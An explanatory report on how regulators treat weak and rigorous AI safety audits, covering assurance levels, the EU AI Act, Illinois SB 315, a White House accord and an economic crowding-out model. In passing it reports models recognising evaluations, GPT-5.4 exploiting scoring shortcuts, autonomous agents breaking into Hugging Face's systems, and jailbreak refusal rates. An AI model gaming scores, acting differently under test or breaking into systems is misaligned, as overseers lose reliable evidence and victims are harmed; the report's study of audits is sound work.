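# When regulators accept weak and rigorous AI safety evidence equally

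## What AI safety assurance is and how its rigour varies

AI safety assurance combines evidence with a judgment on that evidence to show others that a claim about an AI system's safety is true. The claim might be that a model will not help anyone build a weapon, or that a company would notice if someone stole its models. The assurer, who makes the judgment, can be an auditor, an evaluator, a certifier or a rating agency. Customers, insurers and governments rely on assurers because few of them can examine an advanced AI system for themselves.

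The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* lists recent proposals for outside checks, ranging from audits of single uses of AI to a government body that would approve systems before release. Other proposals on the list would place evaluators inside AI companies, or have a government license private bodies, called independent verification organizations (IVOs), to check developers against set safety outcomes.

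These arrangements differ in rigour, which is the chance that an assessment will find and report a serious fault if there is one. If an auditor has an 80% chance of finding the fault but only a 50% chance of being free to publish it, the assessment's rigour is 40%. Rigour also determines how reassuring a clean result should be. If one model in ten has a serious fault and assessors never raise false alarms, a clean result from an assessment with 20% rigour lowers the chance of a fault from 10% to about 8%. With 90% rigour, a clean result lowers it to about 1%, though the certificate can look the same.

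Regulatory credit is what a rule gives a developer in return for assurance, such as permission to sell, a legal presumption that it has complied, a defence against liability, or a lower capital charge (the money that a bank or insurer must hold against losses). Equal acceptance means that weak and rigorous evidence earn the same regulatory credit. Crowding out happens when the amount of rigorous assurance falls because a rule accepts weak assurance. Equal acceptance gives developers an incentive to choose weak assurance, since rigorous work costs more and takes longer. But a developer may want rigorous assurance for other reasons, such as avoiding an accident or winning over a cautious customer, so whether equal acceptance causes crowding out is an empirical question.

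### One safety claim, four grades of evidence

The claim that a model will not help a novice carry out a serious cyberattack can be true because the model lacks the skill, or because it has the skill but safeguards keep a novice from using it. Evidence that supports one of these explanations does not support the other.

The cheapest evidence is the developer's own statement, because the developer has usually run the tests for its own purposes and only has to pay for writing and legal review. OpenAI reports that its model GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in its tests of cyber jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safeguards. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. The figure is useful, but OpenAI designed the tests, ran them and decided what to publish. Such a statement can miss attacks that nobody at the company thought of, and outsiders can't tell if the company has left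 out an unflattering result. A refusal rate also doesn't settle the claim about novices, because they can try again. If every attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, at least one of twenty attempts would succeed about 83% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI also monitors high-risk users, so the true number could be far lower.

In a document review, an outsider reads the developer's test records, safety policies and risk reports. The reviewer might notice that the developer tested an older version of the model, or that a confident conclusion rests on a handful of prompts. But the reviewer can miss gaps between what the documents describe and what staff do, and the review repeats any flaws in tests that the reviewer does not rerun. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors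 keep up with frontier AI development?* that a million documents leave an auditor no better off than none: "These auditors need access to people, primarily." That is an overstatement, since a careful reader can catch bad reasoning without meeting anyone, though not problems that nobody wrote down. The cost depends on the reviewer's hours and on the developer's work in assembling and redacting the files.

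Outside tests of the finished model let evaluators observe what it can do instead of relying on the developer's word. In December 2026 the UK government's AI safety testing body published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Cracks the UK's Toughest Cyber Test in Five Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra broke through in all 12 attempts and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 of its completed runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the private evaluator Irregular, reports a similar jump. Success on "Hard" tasks against real software and hardware rose from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 39% for GPT-6 Astra, though neither model solved a task in the top "Elite" class.

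These results make it very hard to defend the cyberattack claim by arguing that the models lack skill. They don't show whether the safeguards work, because the testers switched the cyber safeguards off (AI Security Institute, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, 2026). Simulated networks are also easier targets than many real ones. The AI Security Institute notes elsewhere that its ranges have no active defenders and no penalties for setting off alerts.

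An outside test can understate danger when the tester's set-up is poor. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) gives several examples. In one set of cyber tests by the UK institute, raising the model's budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the small units of text a model processes) improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the largest budget. A tester who stopped at 10 million would have reported a much weaker model. Models can also recognise a test. Apollo Research, a safety laboratory, checked whether GPT-5.5 would underperform on purpose. In 52% of samples, it found moderate or stronger signs that the model suspected an alignment evaluation. The model still answered correctly, but its suspicion makes its good behaviour harder to interpret. Tests can also overstate what a model can do. The evaluation group METR first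 estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours, then cut the estimate to about 6 after reviewers found that the model had exploited shortcuts in the scoring.

Outside evaluators often have little time to test a model. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) note in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that Apollo and the UK institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They argue that limited access, little information and short deadlines all raise the risk of false negatives, in which an evaluator misses a dangerous capability. The cost of an outside test comes from expert time, computing power and building realistic test environments.

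A long investigation with access to internal systems and staff can examine matters that testing the finished model cannot. For the cyberattack claim, investigators could check that the public product runs the same safeguards as the version the developer tested. They could read the monitoring logs to see whether a banned user opened a new account, and ask engineers whether anyone objected to the release. They could still miss problems in systems they did not sample, or a deliberate effort to deceive them. Long stays also carry a risk. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, told Krywko that placing auditors inside companies is "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

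Investigators must also be able to report what they find. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* drew on unusually deep access to Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, including the raw reasoning of their most capable internal models. No company could veto the public report, but each could redact its own non-public information or withdraw silently before approving the use of that information. METR flagged a redaction only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions. It acknowledges that its need for good working relationships influenced some of its decisions.

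Access of this kind demands a lot from both auditors and developers. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs a counterpart for every development role, because otherwise nobody can audit that role. The developer must supply staff to supervise the auditors and put security controls in place. Charnock and colleagues point out that a longer evaluation can also interfere with the release schedule.

### The AI Assurance Levels

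The AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which date from January 2026, are the fullest attempt to put such differences on a common scale. They apply to audits of frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models. A level describes how much confidence an audit's conclusion deserves, whatever the conclusion is, so an auditor could establish with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor.

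| Level | Duration | Access | What it can establish | What it can still miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of one system, with safety filters on or off; some internal documents; a few interviews | Standard tests reveal no dangerous capability; no glaring gap between policies and documentation | Capabilities that take skill to draw out; undisclosed systems; any intentional concealment |
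| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Partial view of model internals; full safety documents; samples of logs; interviews across departments | The company's own tests reproduce; staff followed the release rules in the cases examined; the audited model is the deployed one | Problems outside the sample; long-running concealment |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full view of all models; continuous monitoring; authority to examine anything | No major undisclosed training run; no material misrepresentation | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself |
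| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks, unannounced inspections, several independent teams | Compliance even if the company is trying hard to cheat | Wholly new evasion techniques; unknown flaws in trusted cryptography |

For the cyberattack claim, an AAL-1 auditor could report that three weeks of queries found no evidence of reliable help with novel attacks. An AAL-2 auditor could add that the developer's own tests gave the same results when repeated, and that the company followed its release rule. The scale's designers count a published review of one company's risk report among the first AAL-1 audits, so a document review with some non-public information can qualify for this lowest level, though a developer's statement alone cannot.

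In January 2026 the designers thought AAL-1 could be achieved immediately. They expected AAL-2 to become feasible by the middle of the year if companies and auditors invested in standard methods and in ways to protect trade secrets. They considered AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible at the time, but hoped AAL-3 would be feasible by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027. They recommended AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They estimated that AAL-1 would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and AAL-2 more than $1 million, and that AAL-3 and AAL-4 could cost several million dollars a year, but called these figures very uncertain.

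*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) calls this the most expansive audit scope in the existing literature. It contrasts it with AEF-1, a voluntary standard for outside evaluators that does not require access to the development process, the underlying code or the people who built the system. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) describes a different scheme, which makes access part of the rating. Its lowest rating means "inadequate access to perform the evaluation", and a system that receives this rating at any stage of its life cycle receives it overall, so a developer cannot make up for denying access at one stage with good ratings at the others.

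### Why a higher price need not mean more rigour

Higher AALs cost more, but Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) give good reason not to treat an audit's price as a measure of its rigour. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, they trained small neural networks to act as auditors, then varied how much access each one had to a model's internals, how many queries it could make and how large the auditing network was.

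Whether extra queries or deeper access helped more depended on the task. When the auditor had to estimate the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups of people, extra queries cut the error by 0.04 to 0.10 for all but the smaller auditing networks, while deeper access cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. When the auditor had to detect whether a developer had replaced the model's real answer with a false one, an auditor who saw only the final predictions did no better than chance, regardless of how many queries or how much computing power it had. The third task was to spot lies by large language models, scored by the chance that the auditor ranks a random lie as more suspicious than a random honest reply, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. An auditor who could see one internal layer scored 0.92 with 100 transcripts, while one without that view scored 0.90 with 3,000.

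Even the best of these auditors, with full access and the most data, saw their average score fall from 0.99 on the type of lie they had trained on to 0.67 on new types. For some types, more access or more data made the result worse. The first two tasks used small artificial classifiers, so the exact figures will not transfer to a frontier model, but money spent on the wrong resource will probably achieve very little there too.

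Zero Energy is the opposite case, a strong test that is cheap to run. According to Faisal, the quickest successful attack took five hours and 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing power. Experts spent five months building the range, but the institute can spread the cost of that work over every model it examines.

Working on site does not guarantee a rigorous investigation either. After autonomous OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, three researchers carried out the only external investigation. According to Goyal and colleagues, the researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices on seven questions that the parties had agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report.

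### Three ways a rule can treat unequal evidence equally

The most visible form of equal acceptance is a rule that gives two or more routes, such as self-assessment and an outside audit, the same legal effect. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes close to this on access. It calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators, which may follow best practice, the state of the art or "more innovative" processes. Charnock and colleagues match these phrases to three levels of access: queries with minimal information, a partial view of the model's internals with substantial information, and a full view with comprehensive information. On that reading, all three count as appropriate. Charnock and colleagues suggest the lowest level for minor updates and low-risk models, and a regulator could insist on that distinction, but the code does not specify what "appropriate"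 means in practice.

Regulators can also end up accepting weak and rigorous evidence equally when a rule requires "an audit" without defining one. Under a White House accord, six AI companies have until 31 December 2026 to hire external auditors who will "monitor model safety" (Stan, 2026, headline of *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). Either a year inside the company or a week with its documents would fit that description. The accord is voluntary and carries no penalties (Faisal, 2026, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*), so no regulatory credit is at stake yet. A statute with the same wording, however, would allow both audits to earn equal credit. Krywko reports that no standard exists for what a rigorous AI audit involves, so regulators could not fall back on professional custom.

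A rule with a pass mark can produce a subtler version of this problem. It may define its terms well and reject poor evidence, yet give no extra credit to a developer that exceeds the minimum. This does little harm if only a deep investigation can pass, but if a document review can pass, a deep investigation earns no more credit than the review. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026) warns that the regulatory floor may become a ceiling as companies aim for minimum compliance. It also argues that the market is unlikely to make up the difference, because buyers cannot tell serious safety work from an imitation.

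A law that requires an audit without defining it needs a definition, and a law with a low pass mark needs a higher one. A law that offers parallel routes to compliance needs either a common standard for them or more credit for deeper evidence. A single law can need all three changes, for instance if it lets a developer choose between self-assessment and "an audit" and then treats any pass as full compliance.

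## Which AI rules give the same credit to weak and rigorous evidence

Whether a rule gives weak and rigorous evidence the same credit depends on who may supply the evidence, how thorough the work must be, who chooses and pays the assurer, what the developer must publish, and whether more thorough work gets more credit. The table compares several American rules and the European Union's AI Act, which treats much of AI as a matter of product safety, on these points.

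| Rule | Who may assure | Required depth | Who chooses and pays | What the public sees | Extra credit for deeper work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, internal control | The company itself | Company checks its own quality system and technical file | Company | CE marking | None |
| EU AI Act, notified body | An assessor that a government has designated | Outside review of the same material, with further tests if needed | Company | CE marking with the assessor's number | None |
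| Illinois SB 315 (audits from 2028) | An outside expert without specified conflicts of interest | Audit of compliance and internal controls, to "generally accepted" standards | Developer | Summary and redacted report | None |
| White House accord (voluntary) | An "independent" auditor or evaluator | Undefined | Developer | No report required | None |
| California SB 53 and New York RAISE Act | The developer itself | Developer's own risk assessments | Developer | Safety framework and summaries of assessments | None |
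| California AB 1405 and SB 813 | Registered auditors | Standards still to come | Not settled | Not settled | Not settled |

### Two routes to one mark in the European Union

The EU's AI Act is the clearest case of a rule that gives weak and rigorous evidence the same credit. Before a company sells a "high-risk" AI system, such as software that screens job applicants or recognises faces, it must complete a conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the Act's requirements on matters such as data quality, accuracy and human oversight. The company then attaches the CE marking, which toys and medical devices also carry, and may sell the system throughout the EU.

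Article 43 of the Act provides two main ways to do the assessment. Under internal control, the company checks its own quality-management system, examines its own technical documentation and confirms that it designed the system as the documentation describes, all without outside review. Under the alternative, a notified body (an assessor designated by a national government) examines the quality system and the documentation. It can demand more evidence, and can run its own tests if the company's tests do not satisfy it. If all else fails, it can ask for access to the trained model. After issuing a certificate, it also carries out periodic audits.

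Only makers of biometric systems, such as face recognition, can choose between internal control and a notified body. They can choose internal control only if they have fully applied technical standards that the EU recognises for this purpose. Otherwise, including when no such standards exist, they must use a notified body. For the other uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including hiring, education and credit scoring, internal control is the only route. (New York City, by contrast, requires an outside bias audit of automated hiring tools.) AI inside products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices, goes through the existing procedure for those products, which often involves a notified body.

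Two rival face-recognition companies could therefore gain the same right to sell with very different evidence. One would have checked its own paperwork, while the other would have been assessed by a notified body, an outside organization with the power to run tests. The notified body's identification number appears beside the CE marking, so a buyer who knows to look for it can tell the products apart, but the company gets no further legal benefit from it.

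This arrangement can reasonably be defended because both companies have to meet the same requirements, and the recognised standards limit how far a company can define safety to suit itself. National authorities can also inspect products later and impose penalties, which makes a dishonest self-assessment risky. Common standards make what the two assessments examine more similar, but if a company assessing its own product finds a serious fault a week before launch, there is no independent assessor to report it.

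It is mostly too early to know how companies will use the choice, because amendments in 2026 delayed the high-risk duties. The start moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. General-purpose models such as GPT-6 Astra do not themselves need a CE marking. They come under separate duties and the code of practice, which does not define "appropriate" access for evaluators.

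### An audit duty in Illinois without a fixed depth

In July 2026 Illinois became the first US state to require outside audits of frontier AI developers. The law, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315), passed the state House 110 to 0 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). It was enacted even though the Trump administration strongly opposed state regulation of AI developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

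The audit duty applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations if the developer and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. From 1 January 2028, or 90 days after first meeting this definition if that is later, such a developer must hire an independent third party to audit it every year. The auditor must have technical expertise in the safety of frontier models and, according to the law firm Cooley, must be free of specified conflicts of interest.

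The auditor must determine whether the developer has substantially complied with the Act and assess the internal controls meant to keep it compliant. The audit report must explain each deviation and recommend improvements, but it need not judge whether any particular model is safe. The Act requires the developer to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, defined as a material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The framework must include thresholds for dangerous capabilities, but the developer chooses them.

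Suppose a developer promises in its framework to test each new model's hacking skills and add safeguards if the score passes a certain limit. One auditor reads the test records, sees a score below the limit and reports substantial compliance. Another reruns the test with ten times the computing power and gets a score above the limit. This could realistically happen, since the UK institute's cyber tests showed large gains from that change. The second auditor has found a danger the first missed, but may not have found a violation, because the developer ran the test it had promised and acted on the result. An auditor could object that the framework was inadequate, but would then be judging the developer's methods as well as its compliance.

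Even on the narrower question of compliance, auditors who check at different depths can report the same conclusion. An AAL-1 auditor who found no glaring gap in the documents could write that the developer had "substantially complied", and so could an AAL-2 auditor who checked that staff had followed the release rules.

Levi and colleagues report that the Act requires the auditor to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". In American accounting, those standards are written rules about planning, evidence and independence. An AI auditor could use much of this to check records and interview staff, but the rules offer little help in deciding how long to probe a model for dangerous skills or how much of its internals to inspect. The AI field has no settled rules of its own.

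Illinois officials could still raise the minimum before the first audits. The Act directs the state's emergency management agency to issue guidance in consultation with the attorney general, and that guidance could describe the access and testing officials expect. Only the attorney general can enforce the Act, including by seeking penalties from a developer that fails to have the required audit. The attorney general might argue that a week with the company's documents falls so far short of best practice that it isn't the required audit, but no court has yet had to consider that argument.

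The penalties are modest for companies of this size. A first violation can cost up to $1 million and each later one up to $3 million, or about 0.2% and 0.6% of annual revenue for a developer that brings in just over $500 million. An AAL-2 audit would cost $1 million or more, at least as much as the maximum penalty for skipping the first audit. Developers have other reasons to obey, including their reputations and their relations with regulators, but the fines alone would not make a deep audit the cheaper option.

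Publication may do more to distinguish good audits from poor ones. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the report to the emergency management agency and the attorney general. Outsiders can compare audits if the redacted copies still show the auditors' methods. But they may not be able to get what the developer has removed, because the Act exempts some related information from the state's freedom of information law, according to LegiScan.

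Under the Illinois Act, a developer with a clean report from a cursory audit has the same standing as one with a clean report from a thorough audit. The thorough audit may also increase the developer's legal exposure, because it is more likely to give the attorney general a list of deviations. Cooley warns that audit reports may become "roadmaps for regulators" by revealing unresolved risks or gaps between written policy and actual practice. The findings could also serve as evidence in lawsuits. Cooley notes that a rigorous audit still has a practical benefit, because it can reveal a weakness while there is time to fix it.

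### The White House accord

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is broader and much vaguer. Leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the two-page document with President Trump. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, though its text leaves open the possibility that its measures will become law.

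The accord commits the companies to four layers of control. A company first builds internal controls to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks. An internal team then checks that the controls work. The company must also "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to the accord's text as quoted in the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026). Finally, an independent committee of the company's board receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

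The outside auditor assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended", and the company decides what is intended. If a monitoring system is supposed to review one conversation in a thousand and does so reliably, it is operating as intended, even if that is far too few to catch a determined attacker. The accord uses the same phrase for the internal team's task, so an auditor could meet the commitment by rechecking a sample of that team's work. However, the wording would exclude a test such as Zero Energy, because the testers switched the safeguards off.

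In early December the companies agreed on a timetable with the administration's AI task force. Stan reports that by 31 December 2026 each company will hire an auditor, form its internal team and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies also aim to hold a board committee meeting by then to review compliance.

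The order of these dates is awkward because a company can sign a contract with an auditor a month before it settles the standards the auditor will check. It could agree a narrow scope in December and write the standards in January with that scope in mind. Or it could leave the scope open and let the auditor comment on the standards as they develop, which would be useful but would make the auditor less independent when judging them later. The audit itself has no deadline, so a company that hires an auditor on 31 December and receives the report two years later will have met the commitment.

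Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, an opinion article for Fortune, argues that two developers could fulfil the accord with "vastly different levels of rigor and objectivity". The accord doesn't specify who is qualified to assess, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai gives the example of an evaluator who accepts a narrow scope and issues a favourable report, which customers then mistake for an endorsement of the whole system. Desai runs Schellman, a company that sells accredited AI assurance and would probably gain business if the accord required accreditation, but the accord's wording supports the criticism. Desai's proposed remedies include minimum qualifications for assessors and outside review of their work. These would make it harder for an unqualified firm to enter the market, but a qualified firm could still accept a narrow scope unless the rules also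 set a minimum depth of assessment.

Loose wording has some merit while assessment methods are immature. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) says it is "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know. If a government wrote today's tests into law, auditors might have to keep using them after better ones appeared. Desai also warns that expensive requirements could shut out smaller developers. Despite both concerns, a rule could still require auditors to disclose their scope, their access and how long they spent, so that readers could at least see what kind of audit it was. None of the accord's four layers requires a company to publish its auditor's report. The signatories have agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, so the companies under audit will have a large part in deciding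 what a good audit is.

### Disclosure in California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act rely mainly on what developers disclose about themselves. Both require large developers to publish a safety framework, assess catastrophic risks and report serious incidents. Neither requires an independent audit, according to Cooley.

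A developer can meet the duty to assess catastrophic risk with a few weeks of its own tests. A developer that invites outsiders to spend months with its staff and internal models has no legal advantage over the first, provided that both describe their work truthfully and follow their own frameworks. Deep outside assurance also has no legal advantage over shallow outside assurance.

Unlike the European routes, the two laws do not create a certificate or mark that could make weak and rigorous evidence look alike, which limits the damage. SB 53 also requires large developers to disclose how far they involved third-party evaluators, so a developer that used none has to say so. A careful customer can take that into account, although "involved" covers anything from a few days of queries to a long investigation.

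### Rules about who may audit

California passed two more laws in 2026 that address the problem by regulating auditors. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* reports that AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors and bars anyone not on it from offering or conducting an AI audit. California does not require frontier developers to have an audit. Illinois does, but it does not license auditors. An auditor based in California would presumably have to register there before taking on an Illinois audit, so California's law may also affect who conducts the audits Illinois requires.

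A register lets the state remove auditors who behave badly. Its effect on rigour depends on what the state requires of auditors to join and stay on it. If they need only supply their details and pay a fee, careless and careful firms will appear on the same list, and the careless ones may look more respectable as a result. Regular inspection of auditors' work would make the register a much stronger control.

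SB 813 is meant to supply standards for independent verification organizations (IVOs). An earlier version of the bill would have given certified developers a defence against lawsuits over injury or property damage. This regulatory credit would have been very valuable to a company facing a catastrophic claim, and a certificate from a lenient IVO would have earned as much of it as one from a strict IVO, unless the state removed the lenient one. The version that passed is far more modest. According to the Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group that testified on both Californian bills, it has the state's Government Operations Agency convene working groups to set standards and procedures for IVOs. The group's description mentions no liability defence. If California adds one later, the working groups' decisions about how deep verification must go will determine how much evidence a developer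 needs to qualify.

The starting point for those decisions may not be demanding. According to the Coalition, state lawmakers are using the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary document from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, as a baseline. It sets out how an organisation should identify, measure and manage risks. An IVO could use it to check that a developer has a process for testing dangerous capabilities, but would need something else to decide how rigorous the testing should be.

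Virginia is at an earlier stage. Its HB 797 directs a state commission to study licensing IVOs and recommend legislation, which could lead to a bill in early 2027. Virginia has not yet decided whether a licence would depend on the quality of an IVO's investigations or only on its paper qualifications.

### Where equal acceptance exists now

The EU AI Act accepts either self-assessment or outside review for biometric systems, which is equal acceptance in the strict sense because both routes give the same right to sell. The Act goes further for hiring software and the other uses restricted to internal control, since a company that pays for a thorough outside investigation gets the same CE marking as one that does not. SB 53 and the RAISE Act also treat deep and shallow risk assessments alike, but the only benefit to the company is having met a duty to assess and disclose.

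Illinois sets a partial minimum for audits. It excludes self-assessment, inexpert auditors and some conflicts of interest, but leaves the depth of the audit to a standard that nobody has yet written for AI. The state's guidance could set a minimum depth, or it could let the market settle on whatever the least demanding competent auditor will sign. According to LegiScan, the Act also contains provisions for interoperability with certain other regulatory regimes. If Illinois accepts another regime's evidence in place of its own, it also accepts that regime's level of rigour.

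The White House accord is voluntary, so a weak audit earns no legal benefit under it. California's registration rule licenses auditors, and its strength depends on the conditions for staying registered. SB 813 will remain an unfinished standard until its working groups report.

Rules can set a stricter minimum. Cooley describes a Vietnamese law that requires conformity assessments, audits and independent testing of high-risk AI systems before deployment, and again after significant changes. A developer cannot satisfy such a law with documents alone, although the depth of the testing still matters. The EU requires makers of biometric systems to go to a notified body if they have not fully applied the recognised standards. But neither the EU nor Illinois gives a developer additional legal credit for exceeding the minimum, so any reward for deeper work has to come from outside the rules.

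## Why developers buy less rigorous assurance when the credit is equal

When the legal credit is equal, a developer will pay for rigorous assurance only if other benefits justify the extra cost. These could include avoiding an accident, winning over cautious customers or being able to show a court that it took reasonable care. Let v be the value of these benefits to the developer, beyond what weak assurance would bring. A thorough audit can also create legal exposure, which lowers v and could make it negative for a developer with serious problems that the audit would reveal.

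### The developer's calculation

Suppose weak assurance costs $0.5 million, rigorous assurance costs $4.5 million, and a rule gives regulatory credit worth $10 million for either. These figures are invented, though the cost estimates for the AI Assurance Levels cover a similar range. Weak assurance leaves the developer $9.5 million better off. Rigorous assurance leaves it better off by $5.5 million plus v. So rigour pays when

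10 − 4.5 + v > 10 − 0.5, which means v > 4.

Developers get the same credit for either kind of assurance, so only the $4 million difference in cost affects which one they choose. Raising the credit to $100 million would lead more developers to get some assurance, but it would not give any of them a reason to choose the rigorous kind.

Suppose v is $0.5 million for developer A, $1.5 million for B and $6 million for C. A would lose $3.5 million by choosing rigour and B would lose $2.5 million, so both choose weak assurance. C would gain $2 million, so it chooses rigour.

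Even without the rule, A and B would not have bought rigorous assurance. This is under-supply, in which developers buy less rigour than would be good for everyone, whether or not a law accepts weak evidence. It happens because v counts only what the developer gains. If a deep investigation of B's model were worth $1.5 million to B and another $10 million to people whom the model might harm, it would easily justify the extra $4 million, but B would still turn it down. *Voluntary Versus Mandatory Audits*, an article by the accounting professor Lennox for Singapore's accountancy institute (ISCA), describes the same problem in financial audits. Lenders and potential shareholders rely on audited accounts without paying for the audit, so companies left to themselves may buy too few audits.

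### How a common certificate can change C's choice

Of C's $6 million, $2 million comes from finding faults early and $4 million comes from cautious customers who value the deeper report. A new law creates a certificate that developers can earn with either kind of evidence. Some of C's customers stop asking what the investigators examined and ask only whether C has the certificate. If the customers' part falls from $4 million to $1 million, v falls to $3 million. Rigorous evidence would then cost C an extra $4 million and bring in only $3 million, so C switches to weak evidence.

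| Developer | v before the certificate | Buys rigour? | v after the certificate | Buys rigour? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $0.5 million | No | $0.5 million | No |
| B | $1.5 million | No | $1.5 million | No |
| C | $6 million | Yes | $3 million | No |

C's switch is crowding out in the strict sense, because C was buying rigorous assurance and stopped when the law accepted something cheaper. A survey taken after the law would show three developers with weak assurance, but would not distinguish C from the other two. To show crowding out, a researcher would need to know what C bought before the law, or have good reason to think C would have bought rigorous assurance without it.

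Equal credit alone doesn't make C switch. If its customers kept reading the reports, v would stay at $6 million and C would keep paying for the deep investigation, which also satisfies the regulator. C switches only if the customers' part falls below $2 million, so it can lose almost half of that value before its decision changes. The example also assumes that the rigour of each product is fixed, although assurers may investigate less thoroughly once a rule guarantees demand for their verdicts.

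### Why customers might stop paying for rigour

The drop from $4 million to $1 million is an assumption, but economists have a well-known reason to expect something like it. *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) describes a used-car market in which owners know whether their cars are good and buyers do not. Good cars and bad ones ("lemons" in American slang) must then sell at the same price. That price is too low for owners of good cars, so they keep them. The average quality of the cars still on sale drops, buyers offer less, and owners of the next-best cars withdraw too.

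In Akerlof's numerical example, this process destroys the whole market. The quality of the cars runs evenly from 0 to 2. Each car is worth its quality to its owner and one and a half times its quality to a buyer, so every car ought to be sold. But at a price of 1, only owners of cars with a quality of 1 or less will sell. Those cars have an average quality of 0.5 and are worth 0.75 to a buyer, who therefore refuses to pay 1. Likewise, at any other price p, the cars on offer have an average quality of p/2 and are worth three-quarters of p to buyers, so nobody trades.

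Assurance should help with this problem, but if customers can't tell rigorous assurance from weak, the certificates have the same problem. Suppose a fourth developer, D, also gets the certificate with weak evidence. C's customers know that one certificate in four rests on rigorous work, but they don't know which one. They would pay $4 million extra for work they knew was rigorous, so they pay $1 million extra for a one-in-four chance of it, and the customers' part of v could fall to that amount. C's work also raises the average, which makes the certificates held by A, B and D look better than they deserve. Akerlof makes the general point that when buyers judge by an average, most of the reward for good quality goes to the group and little to the seller who supplied it.

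The number of developers matters. If forty held the certificate and only C had done rigorous work, C's customers would pay just $100,000 extra. Few companies build frontier models, so each has more influence on the average, and customers have fewer reports to compare. But bad assurance can keep its reputation much longer than a bad car. A car's owner learns its quality by driving it, whereas a customer may use an AI model for years without discovering that its auditor missed a rare but catastrophic fault.

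Akerlof also describes how a merchant who can recognise good cars and guarantee them can solve the problem, and profit from the difference between what owners would accept and what buyers would pay. An auditor with a strong reputation could do something similar for C by making its own name worth more than the certificate. Akerlof adds that such certifiers must be credible. A pupil may have real talent, for example, but a certificate from an unreliable school will not persuade an employer of it.

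### Gresham's law and the missing premium

Akerlof noticed that the used-car market resembles Gresham's law, the old claim that bad money drives out good. He also noticed that car buyers can't tell a lemon from a good car, while people handling coins can usually tell good money from bad, so something else must make them treat the coins alike.

According to Selgin's encyclopedia entry *Gresham's Law*, bad money drives out good when the law makes sellers accept both at face value. If two coins both count as a shilling and one contains less silver, people spend the light coin and hoard the heavy one, send it abroad or clip silver off it. In Tudor England, anyone who refused the king's coins at their official value risked a fine or prison. Sellers expected customers to pay in bad coin and set their prices accordingly. *Salvaging Gresham's Law* (Selgin, 1996) describes the result as a prisoner's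 dilemma, in which each person's best choice leaves everyone worse off.

Without that compulsion, people often chose the better money. During the Californian gold rush, private mints made gold coins that nobody had to accept, and the mints with better coins thrived while less reputable ones failed. Italian florins and ducats became popular in medieval international trade because they kept their gold content, and no government could force foreign merchants to take worse coins.

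In 1986 the economists Rolnick and Weber went further, arguing in *Gresham's law or Gresham's fallacy?* that the law as usually stated is wrong. They found several episodes in which money that the mint undervalued stayed in use, and people charged extra for it. In the early United States, for example, Spanish dollars contained more silver than American ones and traded at a premium of 0.25% to 1%, according to the Chinese University of Hong Kong's *When Does Good Money Drive Out Bad Money*. In 1830 they still made up 22% of the value of coins in the country. Rolnick and Weber concluded that bad money drives out good only when using the good money at a premium is costly.

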